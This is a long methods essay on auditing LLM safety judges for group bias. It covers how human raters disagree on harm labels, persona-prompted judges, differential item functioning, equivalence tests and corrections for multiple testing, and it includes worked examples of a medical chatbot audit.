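Nobody could regrade all 1.9 million answers by hand, but an auditor can have speakers of each language regrade the answers to the prompts with the largest gaps, plus a random sample. Regrading the answers to those prompts shows whether the judge caused their values of τ. The random sample is needed to find out whether the judge is generally lenient or strict towards a language, which no single prompt would reveal.

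Finally, graders who speak different languages may apply different standards. In the joint exercise, a French grader rated an answer as detailed enough to be harmful, while an English grader passed one with similar content. If the same bilingual people grade both languages, differences in strictness between graders are less likely to be mistaken for bias in the judge.

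## Human safety labels as the standard of comparison

Nearly every test so far relies on people to decide which answers are harmful. People could disagree about what is harmful even if their labels contained no random mistakes or prejudice, so an audit's result may depend on whose labels the auditor used.

### One set of conversations, 104 raters

Most datasets have only three to five labels per text, which is too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans label the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 36,400 ratings by 104 people.

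Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". The questions covered serious harm and hatred, but also political controversy and the promotion of brands or celebrities. Two raters could therefore call a conversation unsafe for unrelated reasons.

Google's safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts chose "unsafe" in 30% of conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. A judge that copied the majority perfectly would therefore agree with the experts 66% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of its apparent errors would be conversations it labeled safe but the experts labeled unsafe. The experts define Google's guidelines for raters, so they may have known the policy better than the raters did or applied a stricter one.

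A 2025 analysis of these ratings, using a form of the many-facet Rasch model, reported differences by race.

| Raters | Number | Ratings of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 39.1% |
| Black, Latino and multiracial | 58 | 33.9% |
| White | 25 | 28.7% |

Differences by age and gender were at most 0.12 logits, and none was statistically significant.

### What the race estimates mean

The model predicts the log-odds of an "unsafe" rating:

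$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \text{race} + \text{topic} + \text{gender} + (\text{race} \times \text{topic}) + (\text{gender} \times \text{topic}) + u + v$$

Here u is the rater's tendency to flag and v is the conversation's tendency to be flagged. Asian raters and conversations about gender or sex are the baselines. Because the effect of race can vary by topic, the main race estimates describe only conversations about gender or sex. In those conversations, White raters' log-odds of choosing "unsafe" were 1.05 lower than Asian raters' (p = 0.025). The difference for the combined group was 0.73 (p = 0.059), which isn't significant at the 5% level.

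White raters flagged health conversations less readily than Asian raters, though the gap was smaller than on the baseline topic (−0.37 compared with −1.05). The paper concludes that White raters were more sensitive to health content, because the term for that combination was +0.68, but that term is only the difference between the two gaps. The paper reports one of the 12 combinations of race and topic as significant at the 5% level, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 46% of the time.

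The published fit statistics suggest that the researchers used only part of the data. Two standard measures of fit, AIC and BIC, differ by k(ln n − 2), where k is the number of estimated values and n is the number of ratings. The reported difference is 216.3 and the equation has 30 estimated values, so n is about 10,000 rather than 36,400. The equation also has no term for age, so the age estimates must come from another version of the model. The comparison between Asian and White raters depends on 46 people, however many conversations each rated.

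*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in a larger analysis, which combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, totaling 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Race alone had no clear effect. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely, a difference that a single "Asian" category would conceal. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The results section reports fewer "safe" ratings from older people, whereas the discussion describes younger people as more likely to choose "unsafe". Although the two analyses are good evidence that raters differ, they only weakly indicate which groups are stricter.

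### Why a gap between raters isn't an error

The 2025 analysis calls the share of "unsafe" ratings a "detection rate", which implies that the conversations really were unsafe and that White raters missed more of the harm. The ratings alone can't show whether Asian raters flagged harmless conversations, White raters passed harmful ones, or both.

Both groups can also be right if the same words do more harm to some people than to others. In one conversation that Homan and colleagues describe, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. A Black rater who objects isn't misreading the conversation, even though a White rater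 may accurately report seeing only a confused chatbot.

Some of the disagreement probably still comes from carelessness or confusion about the questions. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate such errors from sincere differences of opinion.

The 2025 analysis also simulated teams of raters who decide by majority vote. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 65.8% for six, 69.0% for eight and 70.3% for ten. The paper recommends diverse teams of eight to ten, but larger teams also tended to be more diverse, so the simulation can't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. A large team can also produce consistent labels while outvoting the few members who recognise a harm.

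### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested whether experts agree with one another more than ordinary raters do. After 90 minutes of training on the rubric, three certified psychiatrists each scored 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages on eight scales from 1 to 5.

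The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor by a common guideline (below 0.40). The table gives the ICC and each psychiatrist's average score for five of the scales, where 5 is always the best score.

| Scale | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
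|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

In interviews, the psychiatrists explained what they had looked for. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

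As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist had described those answers that way. More practice with the rubric probably wouldn't have helped, because they disagreed about what a chatbot should do.

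Like Krippendorff's alpha, the ICC can be low simply because most answers get similar scores. Most of these answers scored well on harm, so the low ICCs don't show that the psychiatrists disagreed widely about danger. The paper's description of C as seeing the most potential harm also reverses its own scale. In the published rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least, unless C used the scale the wrong way round.

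Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm. Scores differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for ADHD, although the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, but it gives no detailed figures. But poor agreement isn't inevitable, since the clinicians who rated conversations for the suicide-risk benchmark VERA-MH agreed much more closely.

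### Asking a model to answer for a group

Recruiting raters from every group is expensive, so a developer might instead tell a judge to answer as, say, a Black woman would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this approach on 23 open-weight models. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. None of these tasks is a safety evaluation, though rating offensiveness is similar to one.

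The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that real people in a group had given:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j\right|$$

Here p is the model's distribution and q is the group's, and a perfect match scores 1. The measure captures differences that averages don't show. For one comment, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but their match score is only 0.75.

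When given no profile, the models generally matched White annotators better than Black ones, and college-educated annotators better than others. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, or about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. On offensiveness, the task most like safety, that gap was only 0.023, and 9 of the 12 instruction-trained models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less rather than to college-educated ones.

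Adding a profile barely changed the average match of these 12 models, because gains for White people and men offset losses for Black people, Asian people and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. The next table shows why, with offensiveness ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Profile | Group's real difference from the overall average | Change in the models' ratings after adding the profile |
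|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models treated women as more easily offended. The researchers conclude that a profile moves a model towards a stereotype of the group.

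Whether that movement helps depends partly on the model's initial ratings. Without profiles, the models rated politeness much too low, at 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Profiles mostly raised the ratings, which improved the match even when the group's real difference was in the other direction. An improved match is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a group's views.

The gains also depended on how the researchers presented the profile. When it was part of an interview, it made the instruction-trained models worse on average for all 16 groups tested. Versions without instruction training improved for every group, so instruction training may be the cause. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may behave differently.

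An evaluation without human labels can't detect such stereotypes. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts with demographic profiles and reported a reliability of 0.87 for GPT-4o. That figure measures how consistently GPT-4o scored prompts on the same topic, not whether anyone in the named groups would agree with the scores.

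### One judge, two sets of labels

In this invented audit, a judge grades 200 answers about a majority religion and 200 about a minority religion. Two panels label all 400 answers, one of members of the minority religion and one of outsiders. The panels agree on the answers about the majority religion. They also agree that 40 answers about the minority religion are harmful, but the members label 40 more as harmful because they politely repeat an old slander that the outsiders don't recognise.

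| | Majority religion, both panels | Minority religion, outsiders' labels | Minority religion, members' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Harmful answers flagged by the judge | 36 (90%) | 36 (90%) | 38 (47.5%) |
| Harmless answers flagged by the judge | 8 of 160 (5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 6 of 120 (5%) |
| All answers flagged by the judge | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The judge shows no DIF between the two religions when its verdicts are measured against the outsiders' labels (the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 1). When the same verdicts are measured against the members' labels, the odds ratio is 3.5 and the delta value is −2.9, which falls in ETS class C.

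Combining the panels doesn't avoid the choice. If each answer had five raters and only one was a member of the minority religion, the majority vote would reproduce the outsiders' labels and the DIF would disappear. Matching answers on the share of raters who object would also miss the DIF. All 40 disputed answers would have a share of 20%, and no answer about the majority religion would, so the Mantel-Haenszel method would drop the 40 because it had nothing to compare them with. The auditor would have to report separately that the judge flagged only 2 of them.

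### Whose labels should count

One option is a single standard for everyone, usually a written policy that trained people apply. It makes verdicts predictable and lets outsiders check whether the developer follows its own rules. It suits harms that don't depend on the reader's identity or opinions, such as a wrong drug dose or working instructions for a weapon.

The main objection is that someone has to write the standard, and that person's views can pass for neutral fact. Jafari and colleagues argue that even averaging experts' scores is a policy choice. A written policy at least makes the choice visible. For instance, it could require every mental-health answer to state that the chatbot isn't a professional, and A and C could both apply that rule even though A considers it unnecessary. A fixed list can also omit harms that people notice. Wang, Díaz and colleagues argue in *Just a Strange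 Pic* that judgments of AI-generated images involve personal, social and cultural perceptions of harm as well as developers' predefined categories.

Labels can also come from the people the content affects. This suits slurs, stereotypes, harassment and coded insults, because members of the group are more likely to recognise the reference and they bear the consequences. Their labels can also prevent false alarms, such as a filter blocking a reclaimed slur. For mental-health answers, the affected people would include patients, whom a panel of psychiatrists leaves out.

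Affected people don't always agree, though, either within a group or between groups. In the lynching example, 30% of Black raters did not choose "unsafe". A post about religion and homosexuality may affect two groups that want opposite verdicts. Small panels are also a problem. Homan and colleagues had only ten Indigenous raters. If a developer replaces those raters with a model prompted to imitate them, the labels may reflect a stereotype.

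The remaining option is to report the distribution of labels, overall and by group, instead of choosing one label. Aroyo and colleagues designed their dataset for this purpose, and *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extends the approach to AI-generated images and also finds that groups perceive harm differently. Distributions suit political topics, dark humour and the tone of emotional support, where reasonable people disagree and a single label would discard useful information. Jafari and colleagues also suggest using disagreement to decide which cases need more human attention.

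A distribution of ratings still depends on whom the researchers recruited, and it can make careless answers look like a minority opinion. It also doesn't settle whether a live filter should block a conversation. About 59% of all raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, so a filter that follows the majority would block it, but the same filter would allow it if it used only the White raters' answers.

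## How to design an audit of a safety judge

An auditor has to make several decisions before seeing any results, including whose labels to count. A hypothetical audit illustrates these decisions. A company runs a chatbot that answers medical questions, and its judge flags answers whose content could lead to injury. Many users write English as a second language, and the company wants to know whether the judge protects them as well as it protects fluent writers.

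In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one feature. Gemma 3 12B's loan approval rate was 3.5 percentage points higher when the application was in flawless English than when it contained grammatical errors. These were decisions about applicants rather than safety verdicts, but a safety judge might react similarly to errors in a question.

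### The claim and the largest acceptable gap

A claim that the judge is accurate overall is too vague to audit. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that checked whether models had made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, was 0.916 out of 1. But on 300 matched cases, the estimated rise in unsupported claims from one follow-up prompt was 9.3 points using the scorer's labels and 2.3 using those of the reference rater, another language model.

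The company therefore writes down a narrower claim that the judge misses harmful answers at most 5 percentage points more often when the question is in second-language English than when it is in fluent English. It makes the same claim about false alarms on harmless answers. Fluent questions are the reference group, and second-language questions are the focal group. The policy covers only the content of the answer, so the same answer should get the same verdict whether the question is in fluent or second-language English.

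Auditors should base the 5-point limit on the harm a gap of that size would cause. If the chatbot gives second-language users 2,000 harmful answers a year, a 5-point gap lets through 100 more of them than no gap would. Auditors should set the limit before seeing the results, because afterward they can always choose one that the judge passes.

### Questions, answers and labels

The auditor collects real questions, with permission, from fluent speakers and second-language speakers. Each group then rewrites the other's questions in its own words. If only the fluent speakers' questions were rewritten, a judge biased against rewrites would appear biased against second-language writers.

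Reviewers then discard pairs whose meaning has changed. This may remove many pairs. An automated check by Arcuschin and colleagues removed 42% of the candidate features because the rewrites had also altered something else. The remaining pairs also need checking. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, three annotators compared 250 pairs for each of two kinds of rewrite, using a scale where 3 meant equal quality. The averages were all within 0.06 of 3, and a formal test showed that any true difference was smaller than 0.30.

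The audit has two arms. In the fixed-answer arm, the judge evaluates each answer twice, once with each version of the question, so only the question can cause a systematic change in the verdict. In the free-answer arm, the chatbot answers both versions. This arm tests the judge on the kind of answers it will evaluate in deployment. Those answers differ between the groups, so the auditor has to match them on human labels and use the DIF methods.

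At least two clinicians label each answer, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing what the audit is about. Each clinician sees only one version of a question, chosen at random, so the auditor can check whether the clinicians' labels depend on the English wording.

The auditor also keeps a separate set of difficult cases, which is good for finding failures but gives misleading error rates. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's positive labels for one prompt were correct in a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

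### How many pairs the audit needs

Suppose a pilot suggests that 8% of verdicts on harmful answers change from flagged to passed when the question changes from fluent to second-language English, and 3% change the other way. With s as the total share of changed verdicts (0.11) and d as the difference between the two directions (0.05), the required number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{s} + 0.84\sqrt{s - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2} = \frac{(0.6501 + 0.2754)^2}{0.0025} \approx 343$$

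The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a gap of this size in four out of five audits. McNemar's test with its usual correction for whole-number counts is slightly stricter, so it needs about 380 pairs. The formula agrees with a table published by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which 400 pairs can detect a gap of 6.3 points if 20% of verdicts change.

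Noise in the verdicts increases the number of pairs the audit needs. If another 4% of verdicts changed at random in each direction, the gap would still be 5 points, but the audit would need about 590 pairs.

Clinicians have to label many more answers when harm is rare, because the 343 pairs must all contain harmful answers. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, they have to label about 6,900 to find that many, and if 1% are harmful, about 34,000. The auditor can't save work by having them label only the answers the judge flagged, because that would leave out the harm the judge missed. Clinicians can write harmful answers themselves, but invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the audit should include both kinds and report the results separately.

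### Reading the results

The company uses 400 harmful and 400 harmless answers in the fixed-answer arm. The table shows how many the judge got wrong.

| Answers | Wrong with both questions | Wrong only with fluent question | Wrong only with second-language question | Gap (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (missed harm) | 28 | 12 | 32 | 5.0 points (2.3 to 7.7) |
| Harmless (false alarms) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 1.0 points (−1.0 to 3.0) |

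The judge misses 10% of harmful answers to fluent questions and 15% of harmful answers to second-language questions. McNemar's statistic is 8.2, above the threshold of 3.84, so chance is a poor explanation for this difference. The gap in false alarms isn't significant, but that doesn't show that it is small.

To claim that no important gap exists, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The usual method is two one-sided tests. One starts by assuming that the gap is at least +5 points, the other that it is −5 points or lower, and the auditor has to reject both assumptions. In practice, the auditor checks that the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5. The false-alarm gap passes this check, but the missed-harm gap fails because its interval reaches 7.7. The audit shows that the missed-harm gap is real, but not that it exceeds the 5-point limit, because the interval also extends below 5.

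*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used the same test and the same 5-point limit, which it chose because the differences that mattered in its data were at least 30 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculated its limits from the data, and warns that these show only which effects the data rule out.

Equivalence tests need large samples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model labels as people do. In its simulations, the equivalence version detected truly equal labelling only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. In the medical audit, with 11% of verdicts changing, 80% power would require about 380 harmful pairs if the true gap were zero and about 750 if it were 2 points. An auditor who only needs to rule out worse treatment of the focal group can use just one of the two tests, which requires about 270 pairs when there is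 no gap.

The intervals also have to account for the pairing. Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 significant biases from paired tests, but 17 of the published intervals include zero, probably because the interval method treats the two versions as separate samples.

Suppose that in the free-answer arm, the judge misses 10% of harmful answers to fluent questions and 20% of harmful answers to second-language questions. If the 20% falls to 15% when the judge sees the same answers paired with the fluent questions, the wording of the question accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points. The other 5 come from differences in the answers, perhaps because answers to second-language questions leave out a warning more often and the judge is bad at noticing omissions.

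If clinicians have also scored each criterion, software such as causalfragility-lab's *aiDIF* can compare differential item functioning (DIF) in the human and machine scores. If a criterion shows large DIF in both, the judge has reproduced the clinicians' pattern.

### What happens with 120 tests

The company also wants to know where the problem lies, so it tests six criteria for each combination of five first languages and four medical topics, which makes 120 tests. At the 5% level, a perfectly fair judge would produce about six false flags. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 99.8%.

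The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, 120, so each p-value has to be below 0.00042. This makes even one false flag unlikely, but each test would need about 840 pairs instead of 343 to detect the gap in the pilot. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false flags among all flags to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, gives each a limit equal to its rank times 0.05/120, finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that test and every test ranked before it.

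| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00042 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00083 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00167 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.00208 |

If every p-value after the fourth exceeds its limit, the auditor flags the first four. The auditor includes the third, even though it exceeds its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would have flagged only the first.

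### Reviewing the flags and testing again

Clinicians and second-language speakers then read the cases behind the four flags, mixed with unflagged cases so that the reviewers don't know which were flagged. They may find an ambiguous rewrite, a wrong label or a criterion that the judge misapplies, and only the last is a reason to change the judge.

The company repeats the four tests on new questions, because gaps chosen as the largest of 120 are usually exaggerated, and a rubric edited to fix particular cases will do better on those cases. Crayton recommends validating again whenever the prompt, the judge, the tested models or the sampling changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a judge's error rates on one agent don't in general apply to another.

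After launch, clinicians should keep labelling a random sample of answers, including ones the judge passed. The auditor can sample some groups more heavily, as long as they know each answer's chance of being selected and adjust for it in the analysis.

### A real audit with a null result

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows how much work a convincing null result takes. In an earlier benchmark of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five models 40,726 requests, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates.

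None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in the rating format (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the 0.090-point gap in the earlier benchmark. The study therefore doesn't show that the rating advantage is zero.

The researchers ran equivalence tests with the earlier benchmark's effects as the limits.

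| Hiring test | Limit | Largest gap the data allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.090 points | 0.084 points | Passes narrowly |
| Ranking, original sample | 0.067 positions | 0.174 positions | Inconclusive |
| Ranking, with 12,000 more ranked candidates | 0.067 positions | 0.052 positions | Passes |

The researchers disclose that they collected the extra rankings after seeing the first estimate. The lending and triage rankings were still too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. The limits came from published effects, so passing shows that a gap is smaller than the published one, but the gap could still be large enough to matter.

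The study also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check whether its method could detect bias. The method estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The medical auditor could run the same check by changing a known share of the judge's verdicts in a copy of the data.

Two other findings apply to any audit. The models always ranked candidates equal when their applications were identical or differed only in a hobby, so those comparisons revealed no preferences. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but only because the test had paired their names with weaker applications. On shared applications, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points. The study examined decisions about people, so its null result is weak evidence about safety judges.

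### A design that hides the group from the judge

Assuncao (2026), in *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges*, proposes a permanent system for judges that grade learners' work. It has five parts:

- The judge scores every response as it would in live use and has no access to the writer's group label.
- A separate program adds the labels afterwards and calculates DIF.
- The program matches responses on human ratings of ability, then uses the standardization index to sort gaps into classes A, B and C, but only when they disadvantage the focal group.
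- A matched-pair test checks that the judge doesn't mark down the focal version by more than a set tolerance.
- Nobody can sign off on the judge unless people have labelled the evidence, the pairs are not synthetic, and both tests are clean.

This proposed design was published without results. Even with the label hidden, the judge can still react to dialect in the text. An audit of a safety judge would also need to check for both harshness and leniency towards each group, because leniency lets harmful answers through. The sign-off rule also makes it easier for a judge to pass a small audit, which is less likely to flag bias. Requiring an equivalence test as well would fix this.

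### Remedies that change the verdicts

*Rewriting the rubric* takes little effort and sometimes works. Zhou and colleagues found that a clearer prompt removed most of GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity to added text. However, adding a definition of hate speech did not clearly close the gaps for women. Giving the judge relevant facts may help more. When Guerra and colleagues showed judges the correct answer, the average gap between the judges' ratings of right and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale. The company could similarly tell a medical judge the maximum dose of each drug. Guerra and colleagues' result concerns overall accuracy, so the company would still have to check whether the gap between groups shrinks.

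Some evidence supports replacing the judge. The strongest models Xu and colleagues tested needed no correction for a preference for elaborate answers. However, a new judge can have new biases, so it needs its own audit.

*Panels* of judges have weaker support. They help when their members make different mistakes, but Hossain and colleagues found that strong models often make the same ones. Asking the same judge again doesn't correct a consistent preference either. Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over both answer orders, and their rankings did not improve.

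*Group-specific thresholds* would flag second-language cases at a lower harm score. This can correct a judge that is too lenient by the same amount at every level of harm. It works badly if the judge is worse at telling harmful from harmless answers. Suppose the judge flags 70% of harmful and 15% of harmless answers in one group. If lowering the threshold adds the same amount to the log-odds of every flag, catching 80% of harmful answers means flagging about 23% of harmless ones. The system also has to know or guess each user's group, and Assuncao warns that making a grader aware of the group creates fairness and legal hazards. Published tests of this remedy on safety judges appear to be lacking.

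Human review of flagged answers can remove false alarms but can't find the harmful answers that the judge missed. If 5% of answers are harmful and the judge misses 15% of those and flags 5% of harmless ones, reviewers would have to read about 120 passed answers, on average, to find one that is harmful. It therefore makes more sense to concentrate review of passed answers on the topics where the audit found the largest gaps. The evidence for review depends on how well the reviewers agree, which varied widely between the groups of clinicians in earlier studies.

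### Correcting the score for each group

A developer who only needs a fair comparison between groups can leave the verdicts alone and correct the totals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, which in terms of the two kinds of error is

$$\text{true harm rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{1 - \text{missed-harm rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

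In this invented example, the judge's unequal error rates reverse the comparison.

| | Fluent questions | Second-language questions |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 20% | 25% |
| Missed-harm rate | 10% | 35% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Flag rate | 22% | 20% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 20% | 25% |
| Corrected with shared error rates | 23.4% | 20.7% |

The chatbot is more dangerous for second-language users, but the raw flag rates make it look safer for them. Correcting each group's flag rate with that group's own missed-harm rate restores the right order. Correcting both with the average missed-harm rate of 22.5% makes the false advantage larger.

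The same thing happened with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

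Correcting each group separately requires many labels. If the company in the example has 2,000 verdicts per group and estimates the error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers per group, the corrected gap of 5 points would have a 95% interval from about −4 to +14 points. With ten times as many labels, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 9.4 points.

A related method, prediction-powered inference, is more stable when the judge is poor. The developer labels a random sample of answers from each group and uses it to correct the judge's error. Suppose people find 26% of a group's sampled answers harmful, while the judge flags 21% of that sample and 20% of all the group's answers. The estimated harmful rate for the group is then 20 + (26 − 21) = 25%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to search rankings.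 In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests corrected this way kept their false-positive rate near 5% even when the judge favoured one group. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the method got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size, at 14.9 points.

Score correction therefore has the most direct statistical support of these remedies, provided that the labels are accurate and cover the same kind of answers as the verdicts. But it corrects only the reported rate, so if the judge also works as a live filter, second-language users will still receive the harmful answers it misses.
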